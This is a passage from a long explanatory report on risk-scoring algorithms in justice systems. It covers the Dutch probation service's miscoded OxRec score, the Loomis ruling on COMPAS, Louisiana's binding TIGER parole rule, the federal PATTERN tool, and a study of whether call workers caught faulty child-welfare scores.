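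A public hearing might still encourage independent judgement, because the judge has to face the defendant and explain the decision aloud. None of these studies tested that. Every defendant in the Dane County trial had a hearing, whether or not the judge received the printout, so the trial cannot show the hearing's effect.

A defence lawyer who sees that a pending charge accounts for three of a client's seven points can also tell the judge that the case behind that charge is weak. But in Dane County the judge and both lawyers either all received the printout or all went without it, so the defence lawyer's contribution can't be separated from the judge's own use of the score. A court could test that contribution by giving the printout to the judge in every case and to the defence in a random half.

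Hausman favours judicial independence as the explanation, and the Kentucky results are consistent with it. Judges there gradually returned to their old habits, and they didn't need a supervisor's approval to do so. However, judges and ICE officers work in different institutions, with different laws, populations and software. No study has varied the decision-maker's independence while keeping everything else the same.

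Researchers have tested some narrower explanations. Angelova and colleagues' findings help explain why some judges override better than others, but not why judges override so often. Albright's later study points to protection from blame, which would make judges more willing to follow lenient advice but does not explain why they so often reject strict advice.

Studying immigration judges could help separate these explanations. They hold bond hearings where the detained person may have a lawyer, but they work for the Justice Department and so are less independent than judges in ordinary courts. The government could show them the RCA result in a random half of hearings. If they followed it as closely as ICE officers do, that would suggest that a hearing and a lawyer offer weak protection without an independent judge. If they often rejected recommendations to detain, that would suggest that the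 hearing itself provides more of the protection.

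## The Dutch probation service's faulty reoffending score

In 2018, Dutch probation officers began using OxRec, a tool that estimates the chance of reoffending. Their version had several software errors, so it miscalculated the score, which the bail studies had assumed was calculated correctly. Nobody seems to have noticed the errors until 2025, when the justice ministry's inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, examined the code. Its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, is the main account.

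### Thirteen answers and a category

Three organisations carry out probation work in the Netherlands, advising prosecutors, courts and the prison service about suspects, convicted people and prisoners. An officer interviews the person and people around them, then works through a structured questionnaire on nine areas of life, such as housing, money and friends. The advice covers the risk of reoffending and any conditions that might reduce it, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place. A prosecutor may use the advice to decide what sentence to demand, and a judge may use it to decide on a sentence or early release. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's internal note *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the advice also influences whether suspects stay in custody before trial.

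Officers must run OxRec for every person they assess, just before they enter their own final rating. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version uses thirteen factors: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence was violent, earlier violent convictions, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

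Each answer has a weight, and the software adds the weights into a total, *L*. OxRec is a Cox regression, a type of model that usually turns the total into a probability with the formula

*p* = 1 − *S*^exp(*L*),

where *S* is the share of people with a total of zero who would not reoffend in the period. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. In a model of this type, drug misuse therefore multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by about 1.5, and being a woman cuts it to about a quarter.

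The software then classes the risk of any new offence as low if it is below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above 50%. For violent offences, the thresholds are 10% and 30%. The percentage and the category go automatically into the officer's report, so the prosecutor and the judge see them too.

### What was wrong with the software

The Inspectorate compared the code with the published formula and found three defects. The most serious was that the Dutch version swapped OxRec's formula for prisoners with its formula for everyone else. As a result, prisoners received scores that were too low, while suspects and convicted people outside prison received scores that were too high.

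A second mistake partly hid the swap. The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they were not in prison, so the swap gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula. The probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament. The ministry mentions other adjustments without listing them, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the six-month rule.

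The third defect was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending. The software used 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowers the added risk from about 77% to 67%. A drug user with a correct risk of 51% would score about 49% and drop from high to medium risk.

Two variables from the original model were also missing. The probation service left out migration background because using it would have breached the constitutional ban on discrimination. The developers gave everyone 30.75% of that variable's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background, instead of retraining the model without it. They also had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software calculates every score as if nobody had a condition such as psychosis. Officers cannot enter such a condition, so the score is too low for anyone who has one. An officer who knows about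 a client's psychosis could allow for this only if someone has explained that the formula leaves it out.

Even without these errors, OxRec worked less well on the Dutch caseload than on the Swedish one. The developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. Eleven of the thirteen variables had different definitions in the two countries. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children. The model also greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor, which corrects the average but doesn't change how people rank.

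### How many categories were wrong

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the correct formulas and weights and once as the probation service's software did.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with the risk too low | 75% | 58% |
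| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the risk categories for general reoffending and 6% of those for violent reoffending were therefore wrong, and most of these should have been higher. The violent reoffending scores were less affected because their formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners are more alike.

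These percentages would hold for real cases only if all combinations of answers were equally common among probation clients, which they surely aren't. If the simulation treated severe mental illness as a yes-or-no answer, half of its invented people had a severe mental illness. The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. OxRec has four categories for length of detention, and three of them are six months or longer. If the simulation gave each category the same weight, about three-quarters of the invented people belonged to the group whose scores the swap lowered. Probation officers also assess suspects and convicted people who are not in prison, and overestimates may have been more common among these people than in the simulation.

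The benchmark is also debatable because the correct version of the calculation included migration background, which the probation service could not lawfully have used. Part of the 21% therefore reflects the difference from a score that no Dutch officer should have seen. A model retrained without that variable would be a fairer comparison, but nobody has built one.

Many news reports gave a higher figure. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that about a quarter of the advice had misjudged the risk. The figure came from the inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), but does not appear in the simulation results. It may combine the errors for the two kinds of reoffending. If those errors were independent, about 26% of the combinations would have had at least one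 wrong category. That would still be a share of invented cases, and the inspectorate did not examine how often officers followed a wrong score in their advice.

### Why nobody noticed

The developers had published the formula, and the Inspectorate credits the probation service with being open about its use of OxRec. This openness didn't expose the defects, because the published formula was correct and the mistakes were in the software. Working out a few invented cases by hand and comparing them with the software's results would have revealed the swap. The service had too few software tests to catch it, did not validate OxRec again after 2018, and had put no single person or body in charge of its algorithms. In Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, Arjen Schmidt of the Inspectorate also blamed a lack of expertise. PATTERN, a risk score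 for US federal prisoners, has had coding errors too.

Officers had little chance of finding the mistakes themselves. Their screen showed the percentage and category but not the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised or lowered the score. A risk estimate that is five points too low still looks plausible, and officers often never learn whether the people they assessed reoffended.

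The training encouraged officers to trust the score. An internal podcast told them not to push OxRec aside, because their own judgement was "just as reliable as tossing a coin". The podcast recommended using both, but the comparison made OxRec look better than it was. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and OxRec's AUC of 0.68 is in the range that the inspectorate calls "limited". If OxRec rated someone low and the officer thought medium, the podcast said the officer could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the next category and adjust their own judgement accordingly. This advice relies on the percentage being accurate to a point or two, but the defects shifted the general score by about five points on average.

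In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and their final rating matched its category in 78% of cases. As the Dane County trial showed, agreement alone does not measure influence, but other evidence suggests that the score influenced officers. Officers told the inspectorate that they gave it the same weight as their own assessment, that it saved them some thinking and explaining, and that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to justify their rating fully and could depart from the score. Only five officers took part in these interviews, but researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had also found that OxRec and criminal history influenced officers' general ratings most, and that OxRec was the strongest influence on their ratings for violence. The researchers did not consider the score decisive for the general rating.

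Officers disagreed with OxRec in roughly 9,600 cases a year and had to give reasons for each override. These cases could have alerted the service to the error. If officers tended to rate prisoners higher than OxRec did and other people lower, sorting the overrides by whether the person was in prison would have pointed to the swapped formulas.

Training officers more and showing them how answers are weighted might help, but would not necessarily make them disagree with the score more often. For men suspected or convicted of sex offences, officers use three other instruments, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. They train for about six months and can see the points for each answer, yet their ratings match the instruments' result in 82% of cases. Some of that agreement may be justified, since the inspectorate found no defects in the software for these instruments. But the probation service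 has never validated them itself, and the labels are easy to misread. "High" starts at a risk of 19.6% on STATIC-99R, compared with 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, and the software shows officers no percentage for STATIC-99R.

### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The probation service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister responsible said that the neighbourhood score measured socio-economic status. Neither reply answered the objection, since a variable can disadvantage an ethnic group even if it does not record ethnicity.

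The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, such as showing that they substantially improve the predictions and that it has no reasonable alternative. The Inspectorate found that the probation service had not met these conditions and concluded that its use of the two variables was prohibited.

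In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary answers, junior justice minister Van Bruggen confirmed that neighbourhood and income correlate with reoffending and that ignoring them could make the estimates less realistic. The probation service will remove these variables only if it finds that they create an unjustified distinction.

Correlation alone is a weak justification for including income and neighbourhood in the formula. Income may add little when the formula already includes employment and education. The probation service put the average effect of the neighbourhood score at 0 to 2%, so it is hard to argue that the score substantially improves the predictions. The service could test this by retraining the model with and without the two variables. Deleting them without retraining would repeat the earlier mistake with migration background,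 because the remaining weights depend on which other variables are in the model. Retraining also carries a risk, because a model trained without migration background may give more weight to neighbourhood if the two are correlated.

### Whether anyone can establish the effect on advice

After the findings came out, the MP Struijs asked how many serious violent offenders had been back on the street early because of the errors. Van Bruggen replied on 4 March 2026, in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), that nobody could establish afterwards whether the defects had changed officers' advice, let alone decisions in criminal cases. Van Bruggen explained that the advice always rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct.

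This is largely right for an individual case. An officer who rated someone medium in 2021 may have relied on a score of 34% or ignored it, and probably can't remember which. But working out the correct score takes only arithmetic. The Inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, which suggests the service kept the officers' answers. If so, it could recalculate the old scores and list everyone whose category changes. Van Bruggen's answers do not mention this possibility.

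Such a list would be useful even if nobody could reconstruct a single judgement. The service could start with people who are still in prison or under supervision, because a new assessment can still change what happens to them. The list would miss some people with severe mental illness because OxRec had no field for it, so officers would have to find them from their files.

Researchers could also estimate how the defects affected advice across all cases. People the faulty software scored at 29% for general reoffending probably differ little from those it scored at 31%, but it labelled the first group "low" and the second "medium". If officers' final ratings jump at 30%, the label influenced them. Researchers could combine the size of that jump with the recalculated scores to estimate roughly how many ratings the defects changed. The estimate would probably be too low, because officers also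 saw the percentage, which may also have influenced them.

Van Bruggen told another MP, Coenradie, that there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably received heavier punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. This offers little reassurance, because the inspectorate did not investigate individual cases. A review could begin with the 97 published court judgments that the inspectorate found mentioning an OxRec estimate. There may be more, since Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

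A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary, quoted in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, said that judges consider all the facts and that probation advice is only one of them. This makes it less likely that one wrong category changed a sentence, but a judge could not have allowed for an error nobody knew about. In the same report, the charity Victim Support said that a score that was too low could lead to earlier leave, lighter conditions or less intensive supervision. A score that was too high could have contributed to unnecessary time in custody.

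### The missing records

The most useful missing record is the officer's own rating before seeing the score. The software displayed OxRec's result and then immediately asked for the final rating, so nobody can tell whether the result changed the officer's mind. For example, an officer might have seen a score of 27% when the correct score was 32%, and entered a final rating of low. The error probably affected the advice if the officer had first thought the prisoner was medium risk, and probably didn't if the officer had thought low from the start, but the file looks the same in both cases.

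Saving the first rating would take a few seconds per case. It might also reduce anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, which the Inspectorate identified as a risk. To trace an error further, the service would need to keep the thirteen answers and the software version with every score, and the officer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it. It would also need to link each piece of advice to the decision that followed, so it could find the people affected and tell the court or prison.

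The law required a data protection impact assessment for these instruments, and that would have been an obvious time to plan such records. The service had carried out one for its advice process as a whole, but it contained nothing about algorithms.

### The case for the score and the delay in pausing it

The probation service has serious reasons for combining a score with an officer's judgement. It cites research finding that the combination can produce better advice than professional expertise alone. It wants to keep officers from relying on gut feeling or unconscious bias, and to give them information about similar people, since they rarely learn how their own cases turned out. Official advisory bodies had also recommended risk assessment instruments. The service describes OxRec as a "mirror" that officers use to check a judgement they have already formed. The studies of bail judges support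 the general idea, but this check helps only if officers form their own judgement first and the score is right.

The Inspectorate warned the heads of the three probation organisations in July 2025, and the ministry learned of the preliminary findings at about the same time. The service did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. Van Bruggen told Struijs that an earlier pause would not have been responsible, because it would have affected the daily work of many officers and the service first had to agree new working methods to protect the quality of its advice. The service had also told the Inspectorate that shutting OxRec down would seriously harm its operations.

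At the usual rate, officers would have run OxRec about 25,000 more times in those seven months. The replacement that the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid describes is mainly a check by a second colleague, which should not take seven months to arrange, although an overnight shutdown could have made the advice less consistent. Correcting the swap in the autumn presumably reduced the damage, but the service could also have warned officers and courts in July that the scores for many prisoners were too low, and the ministry mentions no such warning. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the score was a mirror. If officers had really been forming their own judgement before they looked at the score, they should have managed without it fairly quickly.

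The ministry wants the service to resume using OxRec after verifying all the software and making the other improvements. The inspectorate regards OxRec as a high-risk AI system under European Union law, although the service disagreed. Van Bruggen expected to send parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published it by early October, so it is unclear how far the repairs have progressed or whether anyone has recalculated the old scores.

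## Parole and early-release laws that make a score decisive

A law can prevent officials from overriding a risk score by making the score a condition of release. Dutch probation officers, by contrast, could enter a different rating if they doubted an OxRec score. The best-known US ruling on how much weight a court may give a risk score, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerned sentencing, where judges can still depart from the score.

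### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument that the state's corrections department used. On a scale of 1 to 10, his scores were high for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk tools. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

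Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate. The scores also described how a group of similar people behaved, not what he would do, and they took his sex into account.

The court rejected all these arguments, though it accepted part of the second. Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. Checking the answers guards against clerical errors but not against a faulty formula. The Dutch probation service, for example, entered correct answers into software that miscalculated the result. The court also held that considering sex made the scores more accurate for both men and women, although the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used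 it.

The court took the argument about group data more seriously. It noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision could score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. A sentence based mainly on such a score might not be individualized. The court therefore ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

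Any presentence report with a COMPAS score also had to include written warnings to judges that the weights were secret, that the scores identified high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about minority offenders being disproportionately rated high risk. Two further warnings were that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that its makers had not developed it for sentencing.

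These limits are hard to enforce. Prison is often the alternative to supervision in the community, so a judge who uses the score to decide that supervision would be unsafe has largely decided on prison. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the score had received little or no weight. Nobody can test such a statement in a single case, and the researchers in Dane County could measure a score's influence only by withholding it from judges at random.

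Two of the justices who agreed with the result were uneasy about it. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also disclosed that the court, which had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

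*Loomis* left open what a parole law may do. The court observed that due process may protect people less in ordinary corrections decisions than at sentencing. In its warnings, the court also assumed that the reader is free to discount the score.

### How TIGER became a condition of parole

Louisiana's risk score began as a way to decide which prisoners needed help. An April 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom, traces it to a 2014 federal initiative to reduce state prison populations. The state corrections department and Louisiana State University researchers used a $1.75 million federal grant to develop the score, called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk the most counselling, addiction treatment and job training. A false positive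 does little harm if it only places someone in an unnecessary class, but it can keep them in prison for years longer if the score bars them from parole.

Most of TIGER's factors come from a person's past, such as their crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. It does not count anything people have done in prison to rehabilitate themselves. Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia, told the reporters that work history puts poor people at a disadvantage. Drug convictions put Black people at a disadvantage, because they use drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested more often. The governor's administration did not answer questions about racial bias in the scores.

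Officials began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, as one consideration among several. The current rule comes from a 2024 law summarised in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). Since 1 August 2024, the board has needed a unanimous vote to grant parole, and the prisoner must meet all of these conditions:

- no major disciplinary offence in the three years before the parole eligibility date
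- 100 hours of pre-release classes, if the prison offers them
- any substance abuse treatment that applies
- a literacy, education or job skills course, or a high school equivalency certificate
- a low-risk rating from a validated instrument approved by the corrections secretary

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made a low-risk rating a requirement for everyone seeking parole. Under the earlier wording, which the bill struck out, that rating was one of the conditions for release by a majority vote, but a unanimous panel could still parole someone with a higher rating.

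Act 11 does not name TIGER, and none of its clauses lets the board, a warden or a judge set aside a rating in a particular case. The corrections secretary can approve a different tool, but that would change the rule for all prisoners. Another law passed in 2024 abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime after 1 August, so the rating mainly affects people who were already in prison.

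The Act restricts when the board may *grant* parole but does not prohibit a hearing for someone with a moderate rating. Officials nevertheless cancel these hearings, presumably because the board could not release the person anyway. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *What is Parole?* states that anyone "eligible for parole" has the right to appear before the parole committee. By treating the rating as a test of eligibility, officials take away that right as well as the chance of release. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some were ineligible for other reasons.

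Under Louisiana's parole regulations, reproduced by the legal website Justia, a prisoner with a serious disciplinary report can be considered again after 36 months without another, but a moderate TIGER rating based on old convictions has no such time limit.

### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges when the law took effect. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. The parole board was due to hear his case in September 2024, and his daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk.

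Parole violations count heavily in the score. Alexander had once violated his parole, after a 1994 drug possession conviction, by drinking and staying out past curfew. He said officials told him that nothing he did could change the rating.

Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and the state had already revoked his parole twice. His warden told the board how hard he had worked on his addictions. A board member asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and he said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not violated his parole.

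Allen's success is consistent with his rating, because many people in a moderate-risk group will stay out of trouble. Experts told the reporters that a tool may predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend but not identify which 40. Allen's hearing gave the board a chance to look for signs that he belonged to the other 60. Alexander, who had about five years left to serve, never got a hearing, and his family feared that he would die in prison.

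Alexander's health might have mattered in a medical parole decision. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) tells members considering medical parole to judge the risk themselves, with emphasis on the person's medical condition. It is unclear whether Alexander applied. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More for Years to Come* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the state has restricted early release for severely ill people too.

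### Louisiana's defence

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that so many unrealistic petitions were reaching the board that the prisoners who most deserved release were not getting priority. But the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. This weakens his argument but does not refute it, because the number of hearings does not show how many applications were waiting.

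Governor Jeff Landry argued mainly on grounds of public safety, saying that people released early "come back into the system again and again". State figures suggest that most did not. In January 2026, ProPublica and Verite News reported a five-year reoffending rate of 22.2% for people released on parole and 40.3% for those who served their full sentences. The board had picked the people it thought safest, so the difference suggests that it chose reasonably well but does not prove that parole prevents crime.

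In the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chair describes "careful, individualized reviews" informed by risk assessment. That may be a fair description of the cases the board hears, but a person whose rating rules out a hearing gets no such review.

Parole has become much rarer. In Landry's first two years, the board held 714 hearings and freed 185 people, compared with 1,785 hearings and 858 releases in the previous two. The drop reflects both fewer hearings and a lower grant rate, since 714 hearings at the old rate would have led to about 343 releases. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, pointed out that reforms in 2017 had briefly enlarged the pool of eligible prisoners, and that the people left in prison had more often committed violent crimes. Landry's first two years also include seven months before the new law.

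Nobody has separated the effect of the TIGER rule from these other causes. The most direct evidence is the board's count of at least 70 hearings cancelled because of risk scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024, which leaves out people who never had a hearing date. Webster and colleagues report that the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, predicts the prison population will double by 2034, but that projection covers the whole parole rollback.

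### Changes and legal challenges since 2024

In June 2025, lawmakers created an exception for prisoners whom the federal government wants to deport. ProPublica and Verite News described the first hearings, in which a special panel spent a few minutes on each of nine men and released them all to ICE. The panel did not require low-risk ratings or clean disciplinary records. Only one of the nine was eligible for ordinary parole. Another had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide and obstruction of justice.

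Abbott defended the exception by saying that parole for deportation is "fundamentally different" from releasing someone who is ready to live in the community. That position is coherent if the score is only meant to protect people in Louisiana, but a prosecutor who supported the policy worried that some of the men might soon return to the United States. By making the exception, lawmakers also showed that they were willing to drop the low-risk condition when they had another reason to release someone.

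Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that Act 11 may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment retroactively. Under the US Supreme Court's 2000 ruling in *Garner v. Jones*, a retroactive change to parole rules is unlawful if it creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Louisiana could reply that Alexander's sentence is still 20 years and that the board never had to release him. The challengers have a strong answer, because the board used to release about half of the people whose cases it heard, which gave them a substantial chance of leaving early. It is unclear whether any court has decided the point. The low-risk condition was still in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* in August 2026.

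### PATTERN and federal early release

The federal prison system also attaches legal consequences to a risk category, but allows more exceptions. Under the First Step Act of 2018, many federal prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes. The Justice Department built PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to implement the law. It rates each person's risk as minimum, low, medium or high, and uses separate scales for men and women.

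Eligible prisoners in any risk category earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, and those who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15. Over 720 days of participation, the lower rate gives 240 days of credit and the higher rate gives 360.

The risk category matters even more when someone wants to use the credits. People at minimum or low risk can generally use them to move early to a halfway house or home confinement, or to start supervised release up to a year sooner. People at medium or high risk keep their credits, but to use them they must first reach a lower category or petition the warden. The warden can approve a transfer after finding that the person would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to reduce their risk and is unlikely to reoffend.

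Some routes to earlier release do not depend on PATTERN. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days a year for good conduct and can ask a judge for compassionate release. A residential drug programme can take up to a year off the sentences of some people convicted of non-violent offences. Federal law takes the opposite approach to Louisiana's on deportation, because a prisoner with a final removal order cannot use time credits, even if rated minimum risk.

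Prisoners have some control over their PATTERN category, since the score counts completed programmes, drug treatment and recent misconduct. But age and criminal history also matter a great deal, so an older person with a short record may start at low risk, while a young person with a long one may need years to reach that category.

In December 2021, the Justice Department disclosed that about 14,000 people had ended up in the wrong category. Its review found that PATTERN predicted reoffending fairly well overall for both men and women, but not equally well across racial groups. The tool overpredicted general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian people, who reoffended less often than white people with the same score. It also underpredicted violent reoffending for some groups, so a single adjustment to everyone's score could not have corrected both problems.

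The department introduced version 1.3 in 2022 and changed the thresholds between categories. It expected the change to let more Black and Hispanic prisoners qualify as minimum or low risk. The department's later reviews, published up to 2024, still evaluated version 1.3 and continued to find differences between racial groups.

| | COMPAS after *Loomis* | TIGER under Act 11 | PATTERN |
|---|---|---|---|
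| Effect of a higher-risk result | The judge may weigh it with other evidence | No ordinary parole | Credits build up more slowly and are harder to use |
| Who can depart from it in one case | The judge | Nobody | The warden, for transfers |
| What the person can do to improve it | Little, since it rests largely on criminal history | Nothing, according to what officials told Alexander | Complete programmes and avoid misconduct |

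The warden's power could be an important safeguard or a nominal one, depending on how often wardens use it. Like judges who set bail, wardens are more likely to be blamed for a release than for a refusal.

### The case for binding scores

Supporters of binding scores can point out that officials use their discretion unevenly. Louisiana assigns parole board members to cases at random, so over time they should see similar prisoners. Yet two of Landry's appointees voted for parole in only about 21% of cases, while the chair did so nearly twice as often. A prisoner's chance of release can therefore depend on which members are assigned to the case. The *Loomis* court had the same worry about decisions that rest on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". In the bail research, most judges who overrode a score made the results worse.

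A binding rule treats people with the same recorded facts alike. It can protect officials from the pressure to refuse everyone parole after one notorious crime. If the state publishes the formula, prisoners know in advance what they have to achieve. Elected lawmakers can debate where to set the threshold, which is more open than leaving it to each board member's private standards.

Louisiana's rule delivers few of these benefits because it binds the board only to deny release. Prisoners with a moderate rating can't be released, while those with a low rating only get a hearing before the same members, whose votes differ as much as before. In July 2025, a three-member panel considered Tyrone Charles, who had gone to prison for armed robbery three decades earlier. He presumably had a low-risk rating, since he reached the board. Steve Prator, whose detectives had investigated the robbery when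 he was the local police chief, cast the only vote against him, and Charles stayed in prison. A law designed to reduce arbitrary decisions would at least require the board to release low-risk prisoners unless it could give specific reasons not to.

The federal system comes closer to the ideal. Its credits follow a published formula, prisoners can improve their category, and Congress requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year. Even so, thousands of people were in the wrong category. Applying a formula consistently repeats any mistake in it for everyone with the same facts. A careless board member also does harm, but a different panel may treat the next prisoner better.

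The bail studies do not show that a parole board should have no discretion. Judges at a first bail hearing often know little about the defendant beyond the file, whereas a parole board can hear from a warden who has watched someone for ten years. TIGER includes none of what the warden knows. The few bail judges who did better than the algorithm made good use of facts missing from its formula. Louisiana's board may or may not have been as skilled, but the reoffending figures give no reason to assume it was worse than the score.

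### When an error prevents the hearing

Suppose a clerk adds another man's parole revocation to a prisoner's file, and the extra points raise the prisoner's rating from low to moderate risk. Under Louisiana's rule, he then gets no hearing, where he could have pointed out the mistake or his warden might have noticed it. If a clerk instead leaves out a revocation and the prisoner is wrongly rated low risk, the board still hears his case and can refuse parole.

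The board can therefore find only ratings that are too low. If TIGER wrongly rated 50 people as moderate and another 50 as low, and the board spotted half of the errors that came before it, it would find 25 errors, all of them too lenient. An official who studied those cases could easily conclude that the tool should be stricter, even though its errors were evenly balanced.

A prisoner could try to challenge the rating elsewhere, but Act 11 sets out no procedure for this. *Parole In Louisiana* (2026), by the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections, explains that the department calculates parole eligibility and that disputes about a sentence must go to court. Few prisoners have a lawyer even at a parole hearing. Someone like Alexander, who cannot read or write, would have little chance of finding a mistake in a formula that nobody had explained to him.

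Louisiana could reduce the problem without giving up the rule. It could show prisoners every answer behind their rating before cancelling a hearing, and let someone outside the department correct any errors. It could also track what happened to the people with moderate ratings whom the board released between 2018 and July 2024. The board chose these people, so they are not typical, but their records would show how often it picked people who succeeded despite their score. The board can now add to that group only by releasing people for deportation, and Louisiana will rarely learn what happens to those who are deported.

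## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Louisiana's parole board cannot grant ordinary parole to a prisoner with a moderate risk rating, even if every member thinks the rating is wrong. ICE, the Home Office and the Dutch probation service let staff disagree with the software and rely on them to do so when it makes a mistake. To test whether people catch these mistakes, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. Some have studied software faults that were discovered later. Others have given people old cases with known outcomes, or deliberately put mistakes into the advice.

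### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send the report for investigation. Since August 2016, a risk tool has shown the worker a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If any child scores at least 18 for placement, the tool flags the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

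The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They also seemed to notice scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The workers had chosen well, since the county offered services after investigation in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others.

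Besides the score, these workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

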